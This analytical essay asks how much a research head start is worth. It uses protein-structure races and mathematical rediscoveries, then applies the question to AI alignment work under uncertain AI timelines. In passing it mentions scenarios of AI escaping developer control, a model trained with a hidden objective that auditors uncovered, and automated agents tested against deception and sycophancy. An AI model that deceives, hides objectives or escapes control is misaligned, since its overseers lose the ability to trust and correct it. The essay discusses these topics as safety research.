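The gap between rival discoveries, and even their order, can depend on which dates are compared. In one race, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, both solved the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine. But Irvine deposited its finished structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and released it on 19 June, nine weeks before Leiden. In their *Online Appendix* (2025), Hill and Stein compared release dates with publication dates for 99 races and found that both gave the same winner in 83% of them.

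The typical gap is probably longer than four months, because these races include only losers who had already finished, and because the archive releases every structure after a year, whether or not the team has published. But Hill and Stein left out races with gaps of less than two weeks, which makes the average slightly longer.

They also studied teams that had collected their data but not deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams released theirs 2.13 years later on average. The gap would have been shorter without the rival, because many teams changed their plans when they could no longer be the first to describe the protein's shape. They added more proteins or studied what the protein does.

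A rough correction is possible. The unfinished teams had collected their data an average of 1.6 years before the rival's release. Teams that lost after depositing took about 2.1 years from collecting their data to release, so at the same pace the unfinished teams would have needed about six more months. However, they may have been slower to begin with, and some used the winner's structure as a template for solving their own and might have taken longer without it. Teams that gave up before depositing anything don't appear in the data.

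Researchers may be poor judges of how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely a team was to lose a race after submitting its paper but before publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the rate estimated from the archive is about 3%. Only 9% of the people they contacted replied, and those who had lost a race may have been more willing to answer. The 3% also leaves out teams that lost at an earlier stage.

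Other methods of finding races also miss some of them. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together, but Hill and Stein point out that this misses rivals who gave up or were rarely cited. Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn looked for patent applications that examiners had rejected for lack of novelty, which misses inventors who never applied. Economists have also studied what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies, but these studies rarely show when someone else would have reached a particular result.

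### What publication hides

Long gaps are harder to observe than short ones, because a rival who is years behind usually stops when the first paper appears. Suppose rivals would finish two years later on average, but publish only if they would have finished within four months of the first paper. A historian would find a second discoverer in about 15% of cases, and the average gap in those cases would be about two months. If rivals were twenty years behind on average, the historian would find a second discoverer in fewer than 2% of cases, but the average gap would still be about two months.

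So the gaps between published multiples say very little about the typical gap. The share of discoveries with a second discoverer is more useful, provided that we know how close a rival had to be to publish anyway. If the share is small and rivals are equally likely to finish at any time,

Average gap ≈ longest gap at which rivals still publish ÷ share with a second discoverer

For proteins, a limit of four months and a share of 5% give 80 months, or between six and seven years. Most of the projects in the archive were follow-ups to known structures, so the share of new structures that had a race would be a better figure to use. The 1,611 races are again about 5% of the archive's roughly 30,000 groups of similar proteins. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because teams solved some of these groups outside the years that Hill and Stein studied.

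An average gap of six or seven years may describe very few proteins. If all the races were over a tenth of the proteins, half of that tenth would have a rival within four months, which implies an average gap of about six months within that group. The other nine tenths might have had no rival for decades. The long tail that Li and colleagues found in the protein data suggests that rivals do cluster on some proteins.

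Rival discoveries seem to cluster around the most important results. Papers on the proteins in Hill and Stein's races received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other proteins. A researcher who picks the most obviously important problem should therefore expect a shorter gap between her discovery and a rival's than the average for her field.

Openness also affects how many multiples we see. Structural biologists are unusually secretive, and 80% of those surveyed said they rarely or never share findings before journal publication. Rivals may therefore work on the same problem without knowing about each other until one of them publishes. In a field where people post early drafts, a rival can stop sooner, so fewer duplicates get finished, even if the gaps between discoveries would have been just as long.

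### When nobody read the first paper

Gaps are easier to see when, as with Mendel's laws, other researchers overlooked the first result. Whitty gives several examples from mathematics:

| Result | First found | Found again | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bernoulli numbers, used in adding up powers | Takakazu Seki, published 1712 | Jacob Bernoulli, published 1713 | 1 year |
| The Clausen–von Staudt theorem about those numbers | Clausen and von Staudt, 1840 | Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1911 | 71 years |
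| Most of the O'Nan–Scott theorem about permutations | Camille Jordan, 1870 | Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott, 1979 | 109 years |
| The semiregular tilings of the plane | Johannes Kepler, 1619 | Paul Robin, 1887 | 268 years |

Seki's and Bernoulli's work was published one year apart, but both men were already dead by then, so their discoveries may have been further apart.

A long gap in this table doesn't show that a result was hard to find. Whitty quotes the mathematician Peter Cameron, who suggests that people overlooked Jordan's work because it had little use until mathematicians were classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Jordan had almost no rivals for a century, until the theorem became useful and O'Nan and Scott each proved it independently in 1979.

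The table also depends on how one describes each result. Whitty notes that the Bernoulli numbers were essentially present in a formula that Johann Faulhaber published in 1631. If that counts as the discovery, Faulhaber was first and the next publication came 81 years later. Hill and Stein face the same problem with proteins, and they treat two as the same if at least half of their amino-acid sequences match. A stricter rule would leave fewer races, because it would class some rivals as working on different proteins.

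Lists compiled by hand also favour famous discoveries. Historians have searched for rivals to Newton far more thoroughly than for rivals to an obscure chemist, and quarrels over priority leave letters that make multiple discoveries easy to find. Famous discoveries may also have had more rivals in the first place, so it is hard to tell how much of their greater share of the lists comes from more thorough searching.

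### Nineteen days in autumn 2023

Sparse autoencoders, a method for finding out what a language model represents internally, are an example from AI alignment with well-documented dates. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers would like each number to correspond to one concept, but many correspond to several unrelated ones. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

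A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these directions. It turns an activation x into a longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then uses them to rebuild x:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the features)

The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction. The penalty λ discourages the network from using many features at once, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept.

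Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted a paper on 15 September 2023 applying this method to two small open language models. Nineteen days later, on 4 October, Trenton Bricken and a large team at the AI company Anthropic published a much longer study of a single-layer model. They separated 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and human raters found most of these features far easier to interpret than the neurons.

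The Anthropic team must have done most of its work before Cunningham's paper appeared, because nobody could have produced its study in the nineteen days between the two papers. The case therefore resembles the races in which both teams had already deposited a protein. Without Cunningham and his colleagues, the method would have arrived less than three weeks later. Losing the Anthropic study would not have delayed the method at all, but there would have been less evidence for it and it would probably have received less attention.

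The two groups worked separately but shared much of the idea. In September 2022, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators published a study of superposition in toy models, which listed ways to deal with it, including looking for a larger set of directions, as sparse autoencoders do. That December, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the company Conjecture posted early results with sparse autoencoders, mostly on artificial data. Sharkey later co-authored Cunningham's paper, and the Anthropic team cited the December report.

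The gap is much longer if one describes the discovery more broadly. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a related method, dictionary learning, to a language model in 2021, and Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding in 1996 to explain how the brain might represent images. The general idea is decades old, but it took people worried about superposition to apply it in this way. Two groups did so within thirteen months once the toy-model study made the problem widely known.

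In late October 2023, a third group, Alex Tamkin and colleagues, published a different method with much the same aim. Their codebook features restrict a model's activations to sums of a few vectors from a fixed list. Without the first two groups, researchers might have developed codebooks further and come to sparse autoencoders later or not at all.

Publishing the method attracted more researchers to it. By the summer of 2024, Anthropic had applied it to one of its commercial models, OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released more than 400 trained autoencoders for others to use.

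Later results were less encouraging. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple linear classifier at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give them lower priority. That month, Anthropic described an exercise in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. They also found that autoencoders with partly random components did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

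The method may still prove valuable, since researchers have built newer tools on it. But having it nineteen days earlier made little difference unless somebody used those days for something urgent. If the Anthropic study had a large counterfactual impact, it was probably because it led many other people to work on the method. That may have been good or bad, depending on what they would have done instead.

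### How many rivals an alignment researcher has

The AI safety field is small but growing quickly. Stephen McAleese, who has counted the staff of AI safety organisations, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical research and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. If the technical side kept growing at the same rate, it would have had about 750 people by autumn 2026. These counts probably miss many academics who do relevant work but don't describe it as AI safety.

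A field of six hundred people is very small compared with most sciences, which suggests long gaps between rival discoveries. The researchers cluster, so some lines of research have dozens of teams and others have one person. If they were spread evenly over thirty lines and worked in teams of four, each line would have five teams.

Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave another reason to expect long gaps. In a 2023 post titled *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*, he argued that adding more talented people does little to speed up a solution to AI alignment. In his experience, the most talented researchers tend to pursue their own visions of the problem and contribute little to one another's. If he is right, a researcher who abandons such a vision may leave nobody else pursuing it.

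But a long lead is less valuable when people don't build on one another's work, because they may not use the leader's result either.

Sparse autoencoders are at least a partial counterexample to Soares's claim, because several companies and many independent researchers soon worked on the same method and improved one another's versions. Soares could reply that this was easier work, in which people can see what to do next, and that the hardest parts of alignment are not like that. The later disappointments lend some support to his reply, but they don't show that other approaches would have done better.

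Gaps seem to be short elsewhere in the field too. Between June and October 2023, three groups published ways of changing a language model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues used this to make answers more truthful, Alex Turner and colleagues to change their topic and tone, and Andy Zou and colleagues to control traits such as honesty. Whether this was one discovery or three again depends on the description, but if any one of the groups had not published, the basic technique would still have been available within months.

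Advice to newcomers can also shorten the gap between rival discoveries. At the end of 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda began publishing a list of 200 open problems, many of which required only small models and little money. A list like this brings more people into the field and makes it easier for them to start. It also makes two of them more likely to choose the same problem without knowing it.

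The growth of laboratory teams has mixed effects on the gap between rival discoveries. A company can assign a dozen people to a promising idea within a week, so a lone researcher working on the same idea may have only a short lead. But few groups have the large models or computing power that some experiments require. Whitty similarly argues that when a mathematical proof depends on very elaborate methods, the few people who can use them tend to coordinate, so two groups are less likely to find the proof at the same time. His example is a conjecture about colouring graphs that two sources proposed independently in 1977. Tom Fowler proved it in 1998 using such methods, and Whitty thinks it very unlikely that anyone else would have proved it that year.

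AI companies compete with one another, so they have less reason to coordinate than those mathematicians did. They also hire from one another, and their employees read the same papers. For work that only these companies can do, the gap between rival discoveries may be short if several of them think the work is worth doing, and very long if only one does.

All this suggests that the gap varies widely with the kind of alignment research. If a question is on a public list and a student can answer it with a small open model, a researcher should expect a rival within months. If a paper invents its own question, as "Logical Induction" largely did, a gap of years is plausible, although no dataset measures such cases. A fast-growing field can also turn the second kind of problem into the first, as "Toy Models of Superposition" did for superposition.

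Secrecy adds a further difficulty, because a company may solve a problem and keep the answer to itself, as Newton did with calculus. If an outsider then publishes the answer, the outsider's lead lasts until the company would have published it or someone else would have found it. If the company never meant to publish, its earlier discovery doesn't shorten that lead.

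## What a head start is worth when advanced AI sets a deadline

A medical treatment that appears six months early helps people who fall ill in those six months. An alignment result may help nobody until a company builds an AI system dangerous enough to need it, and a result found after that may come too late. If so, a six-month lead over a rival matters only if the dangerous system arrives between the two results.

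### The chance of being just in time

Suppose A publishes a result at t1, and B would otherwise have published it at t2. In either case, companies can't use the result immediately. Somebody first has to read the paper, test the idea on a large model and build it into the company's training process. The lag, a, is the time these steps take. The deadline is the uncertain date after which a result comes too late to affect the first dangerously capable AI systems.

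If the deadline falls before t1 + a, both researchers are too late. If it falls after t2 + a, B would have been in time anyway. A's lead matters only if the deadline falls in between, so

Value of the head start = q × V × [F(t2 + a) − F(t1 + a)]

F(t) is the probability that the deadline has passed by time t, so the bracket is the probability that it falls during A's lead. V is the value at stake, and q is the probability that a disaster would happen without this result but not with it.

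Nobody seems to have published the formula in this form, but closely related work exists. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord considers whether to write a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This is the same calculation for an author with no rival, since F(t2 + a) is then 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* considers how fast a funder should spend a limited budget when nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive.

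When the gap is short, the bracket in the formula is roughly the gap multiplied by the yearly chance that the deadline falls at about the time the result becomes usable. Doubling a short lead therefore roughly doubles its value, as it does for a medical treatment in the speed-up model. But with a deadline, a month's lead can be worth far more at one date than at another.

### Short and long timelines

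The simplest assumption about the deadline is that it has the same chance of arriving every year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. If the median is m years away, then

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

A median of two years until the deadline means a 29% risk each year, and a median of 24 years means just under 3%. Suppose that A's result will be usable in one year and B's would be usable six months later. With the two-year median, the chance that the deadline falls between those dates is 2^(−0.5) − 2^(−0.75), or about 11%. With the 24-year median, it is 1.4%.

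Suppose the disaster would kill eight billion people and q is one in a thousand. The six-month lead then saves about 900,000 lives in expectation on the shorter timeline and 110,000 on the longer one. If q is one in a million, these become 900 and 110. Nobody has a good way to estimate q, so the formula is more useful for comparing projects than for working out what any one is worth.

Whether a shorter timeline makes a head start more valuable depends on when the result becomes usable. If A's result needs five years and B's would need five and a half, the chance that the deadline falls between them is 2.8% with the two-year median and 1.2% with the 24-year median. The shorter timeline has lost most of its advantage by then, because on that timeline the deadline will probably have passed before either result is ready. For results that take longer than about 7.6 years, a six-month lead is worth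 more on the longer timeline.

For any result, a small lead is most valuable at a particular timeline. If the result will be usable in one year, a six-month lead is worth most when the median deadline is about ten months away. If it will take five years, the lead is worth most when the median deadline is a little over three and a half years away. A much earlier deadline leaves no time to use the result, and a much later one leaves enough time for B's version to be ready too.

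A researcher can also choose a chance they consider worthwhile and calculate the lead it requires. For a result usable in one year to have a 5% chance of being just in time, A must be about two and a half months ahead of B if the median is two years, but about 22 months ahead if it is 24 years. Wentworth's low opinion of short leads is therefore easier to defend on long timelines. A lead of nineteen days, like the one between the two sparse autoencoder papers, would give such a result a 1.3% chance on the shorter timeline and 0.15% on the longer one.

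For someone still deciding whether to race twenty equally good rivals, the expected time saved was only nine days. Even with the two-year median, nine days raises the chance of having the result in time by about half a percentage point.

Long gaps change the comparison:

| A's result | Chance that the deadline falls during A's lead, median 2 years | Median 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Usable in 1 year, B six months behind | 11% | 1.4% |
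| Usable in 5 years, B six months behind | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Usable in 5 years, B five years behind | 15% | 12% |
| Usable in 10 years, B ten years behind | 3% | 19% |

If A is five years ahead of anyone else, a deep result that takes five years to become usable is slightly better than the quick one even with the two-year median, and about eight times better with the longer median. This assumes that A is equally likely to succeed at both and that both results are equally likely to be the missing piece. But deep problems are usually harder. If A is certain to finish the quick project but has only a one in three chance of solving the deep one, the quick project is about twice as good with the two-year median, and the deep one is still nearly three times as good with the longer median.

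### Results that take years to use

Researchers partly control the lag between publication and use. Suppose A publishes a theoretical paper today, and engineers need two years to turn it into a working method. B would have published six months later, but with code that companies could use after another year. B's version would have been ready first, so A gains nothing by publishing first. A's paper does harm if B reads it and gives up, because the method is then ready in 24 months instead of 18. With a two-year median for the deadline, the chance that the method is ready in time falls from 59% to 50%. A researcher who expects a close race may gain more by writing clear code, or by talking to the engineers who would use it, than by publishing a month sooner.

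Foundational results have long lags because other research has to come in between, and better code can't remove that delay. Nate Soares, who doubted that adding more researchers does much to speed up alignment, explains this by distinguishing parallel research, which more people can finish sooner, from serial research, where somebody has to understand each step well before anyone can attempt the next.

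He illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Nine hundred of these come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other hundred consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years would be fatal because the 25-year pieces would be unfinished, even if the change somehow allowed researchers to complete all 900 person-years of parallel work.

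Soares thinks that observing how current AI systems behave is mostly parallel work, since many people can observe at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He compares finding these concepts to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks required somebody to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. He also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that replacing them may take a new generation.

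If A's result is the first step in a serial chain of 25 years, a is at least 25 years. If the median time to the deadline is two years, the chance that it is at least that far away is about 1 in 5,800, so a six-month lead hardly matters. With a 24-year median, that chance is nearly half, and the same lead has a 0.7% chance of being decisive. Even the 0.7% figure assumes that researchers start each later step as soon as the previous one is complete.

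Soares offered the 25 years as an illustration, and nobody knows how much serial work alignment needs. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to do work that reduces existential risk, Ord listed serial depth as one reason to start early, but said he was least certain of that one. Based on examples from business, he thought a long sequence of stages might require starting at most a couple of years ahead. Business examples such as software projects may be a poor guide to a field that still lacks its basic concepts. But Soares's historical examples are among the deepest ideas in mathematics and physics, and useful alignment work may not need ideas that deep.

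His distinction implies a trade-off for a researcher who expects the deadline soon. Parallel work can be ready in time, but many people can do it, so someone else would probably finish it soon after. On serial work, the researcher may be years ahead of everyone else but still finish too late. The best projects on a short timeline would be quick to use and unlikely to occur to anyone else, such as a test for a dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

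Ord's 2014 essay also gave reasons to wait. It called people who work on a distant danger "nearsighted" because they may choose the wrong risk, the wrong approach, or something that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought specific research done then might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. He suggested that people spend the early years attracting others to the field and working out its direction. But at that time, a survey of 174 experts gave 2040 as the median date for roughly human-level AI. When the deadline may be two years away, people who wait for a clearer view of the problem will have little time left to work on it.

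### How soon the deadline might be

A median of two years is no longer at the extreme end of published forecasts. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and humans lose control. In the group's November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress much.

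Other forecasts give much later dates, partly because they are about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 |
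| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over if it were misaligned, and that doubles the speed of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The last forecast comes from an expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Combined with the last forecast, this implies only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the panel's overall median is later than 2050.

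None of these events is exactly the alignment deadline. Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, counts a system as general only if it can, among other things, assemble a model car. A system that couldn't do this might still be able to escape its developers' control. A system could also be dangerous long before it outperformed most professionals in every occupation. The superhuman AI researcher might itself be harmless, but a company could use it to build a dangerous system a few months later.

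Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists some of the events that people mean by "timelines", from the first system with a given ability to the death of everyone on Earth. The one that best matches the deadline is what he calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice, though it may be hard to recognise at the time. Ord accepts that his own definition is vague, but prefers it to a precise milestone such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, because one would still have to guess how long before or after that milestone alignment researchers had to finish.

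METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason for the latest change in the AI Futures forecasts. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic gave it access to staff and internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 times. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

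Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November 2026, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them. Most of the extrapolations they then tried had the superhuman AI researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and a version of their own model adjusted to fit METR's estimate gave February 2027. Cotra observed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

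Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems completing much shorter research tasks than such forecasts imply, and that the difference is growing. Data about real work are probably a better guide than benchmarks to what AI can do in a laboratory today, but they don't rule out a sudden improvement, and the companies have released only part of what they know. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%, and warns against plans that fail if it takes longer.

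Forecasts can also change faster than anyone can finish a research project. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Three months later, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. For someone who had begun a three-year project in August, the chance of finishing in time would have fallen sharply before the end of the year, without their learning anything new about alignment.

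### Planning without a date

Ord advises taking the whole range of dates seriously. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and that forecasters are less certain than their medians suggest. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that is as good as top experts at virtually everything was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

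Someone who thinks the two-year and 24-year medians are equally plausible can average the deadline formula's results for each. A six-month lead then has a 6.3% chance of being decisive for a result usable in one year, and a 2% chance for one that needs five years. Using only the overall median, about five and a half years, would give 5.4% and 3.3%. The first figure is about right, but the second is much too high, because this method gives too much weight to deadlines in the middle, which neither forecast makes especially likely.

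Ord concludes that people who want AI to go well probably do too little work that takes five years or more to pay off, including foundational research. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years, it would remain their best about half the time after they allowed for AI timelines. The best option is often several times better than the next, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best. This reasoning seems right if there is only a 20% chance that the deadline falls within five years. With a two-year median, a five-year project loses 82% of its value, so it would have to be more than five times as good as something usable immediately to be the better choice.

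One of Ord's readers replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. The reader argued that work aimed at an early deadline usually remains useful if AI takes longer, whereas slow work seldom helps if AI comes soon.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, provides another reason to give early deadlines extra weight, even when they are less likely. If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each piece of work has a better chance of making the difference. He compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that:

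Value of work for early AI ÷ value of work for later AI = (pE/pL) × (nE/nL) × (rL/rE)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how useful today's work would be in it, and r is the total work people would do before the deadline. The last ratio is inverted because an extra unit of work adds less when the total is larger, as in his model of problems of unknown difficulty.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that today's work would be 1.5 times as useful if AI came early, and that ten times as much work would get done if it came later. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though early AI was less likely.

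Cotton-Barratt didn't trust the exact figure. Using the lowest estimate of the last ratio, 1.4 instead of ten, would make work aimed at early AI less than half as valuable as work aimed at later AI. He also tried a model in which work today attracts more people to the problem, and it made work aimed at later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. He concluded that neither case was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one could beat a typical one in the other.

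His argument implies that q in the deadline formula may be higher when the deadline is early, because fewer other results will be available to prevent the disaster. The calculations above kept q the same for both timelines, so they may understate the value of quick results. But an early deadline could also lower q. If researchers still lack ten essential results when the dangerous system arrives, getting one of them six months earlier will not prevent the disaster.

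### Moving the deadline

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down and give safety research an extra year or two to catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR was assessing Anthropic at the time and found that the company's own progress had roughly doubled in speed.

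A one-year delay to the deadline has the same effect on a result's chance of being in time as finishing the result one year sooner. It also does this for every alignment project at once, including those on which nobody has a lead. Suppose that companies stop for a fixed period, during which the deadline can't fall, and that the two-year median applies from then on:

| | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
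|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a result usable in 1 year is in time | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that a six-month lead on it is decisive | 11% | 16% | 0% |
| Chance that a result usable in 5 years is in time | 18% | 25% | 35% |
| Chance that a six-month lead on it is decisive | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |

The two-year delay makes the lead on the quick result worthless, because B's version would also be ready before the companies started again. For the slow result, the delay doubles both the chance that it is ready in time and the value of a lead. With a 24-year median, a delay of a year or two would change these figures very little.

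The one-year delay makes the lead on the quick result more valuable because A's result becomes usable on the day the companies start again, when the deadline is least likely to have passed. If companies instead worked at half speed for two years, they would also lose one year of progress, but the deadline could still fall during that time. The lead on the quick result would then have a 7% chance of being decisive, compared with 11% without any slowdown. The lead on the five-year result would have the same 4% chance of being decisive under either plan.

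A slowdown may also delay some of the research it is meant to help. If companies stop training new models, people who study the newest models will have less to work with, and those who rely on AI assistants will not get better ones. Serial theoretical work should suffer least, since it mostly needs time. According to Soares, it also gains most from a delay, because more money or staff can't replace the missing years. By contrast, alignment work that also makes AI more capable may bring the deadline forward for everyone else.

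Nobody knows whether companies will slow down. In early December, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described a second essay in which Amodei set out what legislation should include, and an OpenAI proposal for measuring progress so that companies could pace it. The AI Futures forecasts assume no substantial slowdown, so a researcher who thinks one is likely should use a later deadline. A possible slowdown is a reason to choose a slow project over a quick one, but only in proportion to its probability.

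### When more than one date matters

A late result may still have some value, although the formula so far has used a single deadline after which a result is worth nothing. A company may build a dangerous system, notice the danger and keep it switched off while researchers catch up. A second company may build one a year later, and a result that came too late for the first system may still make the second safe. The formula can allow for this by counting only the part of V that is lost when a result is late. If a late result keeps 40% of its value, the head start is worth 60% of what it would be if late results were worth nothing.

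The deadline may also be earlier than outside researchers think. According to The Indian Express, the AI systems behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased internal models, and the company had finished training three of them between July and October. The deadline may therefore depend on systems that outside researchers have never seen. If a company has to choose its training methods six months before it finishes a model, a result has to be usable by then to affect that model, which is more than six months before the public hears of the model.

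A result may also solve only part of the problem. Suppose a method for detecting deception would reduce the chance of disaster from 20% to 18%. The calculation can then use this reduction of two percentage points in place of q. A six-month lead with an 11% chance of being decisive lowers the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. Partial results can be easier to value than complete ones, since people can test whether a method detects deception in existing models, although it might fail on more capable ones.

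If safety requires several results, a head start on one of them may be worth much less. Suppose A's result will be usable in 12 months and B's would be usable in 18, but both are useless without a second result, from someone else, that will be ready in 15 months. Then only the last three months of A's lead can matter. If the median time to the deadline is two years, the deadline has about a 5% chance of falling in those three months, compared with 11% for the full six. If the second result takes two years, A's lead is worth nothing, because B's result would also be ready by then.

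The person working on the second result would be in a better position. Bringing it forward by six months, from 24 months to 18, gives them a 9% chance of making the difference, whether or not A beat B. So before racing a close rival, it is worth asking which necessary result will probably be ready last, and whether anyone is working on it.

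## Whether AI systems will close the gap

The next to reach a result may be an AI system rather than another person. If AI systems can soon do alignment research quickly, they could find within a few years what would have taken people decades. The only person working on a problem today might then have a much shorter lead than the lack of human rivals suggests.

### How a faster rival shortens the lead

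Suppose A publishes at t1, and human rivals would have needed another Δ years. On a date S during that gap, AI systems start to make research m times as fast. The rivals work at their usual pace until S and then finish what remains in 1/m of the time, so

Shortened gap = (S − t1) + (Δ − (S − t1)) ÷ m

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a published forecast. If A publishes in six months, the rivals would normally publish five years after that (Δ = 5). Two years from now, AI starts to make research ten times faster (m = 10). The rivals therefore work at human pace for the first year and a half after A publishes, then finish the remaining 3.5 years of work in 0.35 years. The gap falls from 5 years to 1.85.

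| Gap at human pace | Research twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Almost instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 years | 3.25 years | 1.85 years | 1.5 years |
| 20 years | 10.75 years | 3.35 years | 1.5 years |

Suppose a researcher makes a discovery 18 months before AI systems can start working on the problem. However fast the systems are, they can't cut the researcher's lead to less than 18 months. Leads shorter than that don't change, because someone else would have made the discovery before the systems started. The longest leads shrink the most.

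This weakens Wentworth's case for neglected problems. In the earlier example, the popular problem was worth three months on average and the neglected one a year. If research becomes ten times faster two years from now, the neglected problem's twenty-year lead shrinks to 3.35 years. A 5% chance of that lead is worth only two months, which makes the popular problem the better choice.

Foundational results lose even more of their lead, because people use them later. Suppose either version of a result needs five years of further work at human pace before companies can use it. If AI systems speed up this work too, A's version is usable 2.35 years from now and B's 2.85 years from now. A was five years of human research ahead, but its version becomes usable only six months earlier.

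The formula assumes that all the work speeds up equally. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's finding that human code review became the bottleneck as its model Claude wrote more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. If half of the rivals' remaining work still goes at human pace, the five-year gap falls to about 3.4 years instead of 1.85.

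### Agents against alignment researchers

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose a method, test it and try again. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that such agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then tested agents on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong).

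For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time and compared scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The overall score was zero if the model's score on any one benchmark did not improve, and the experimenters rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

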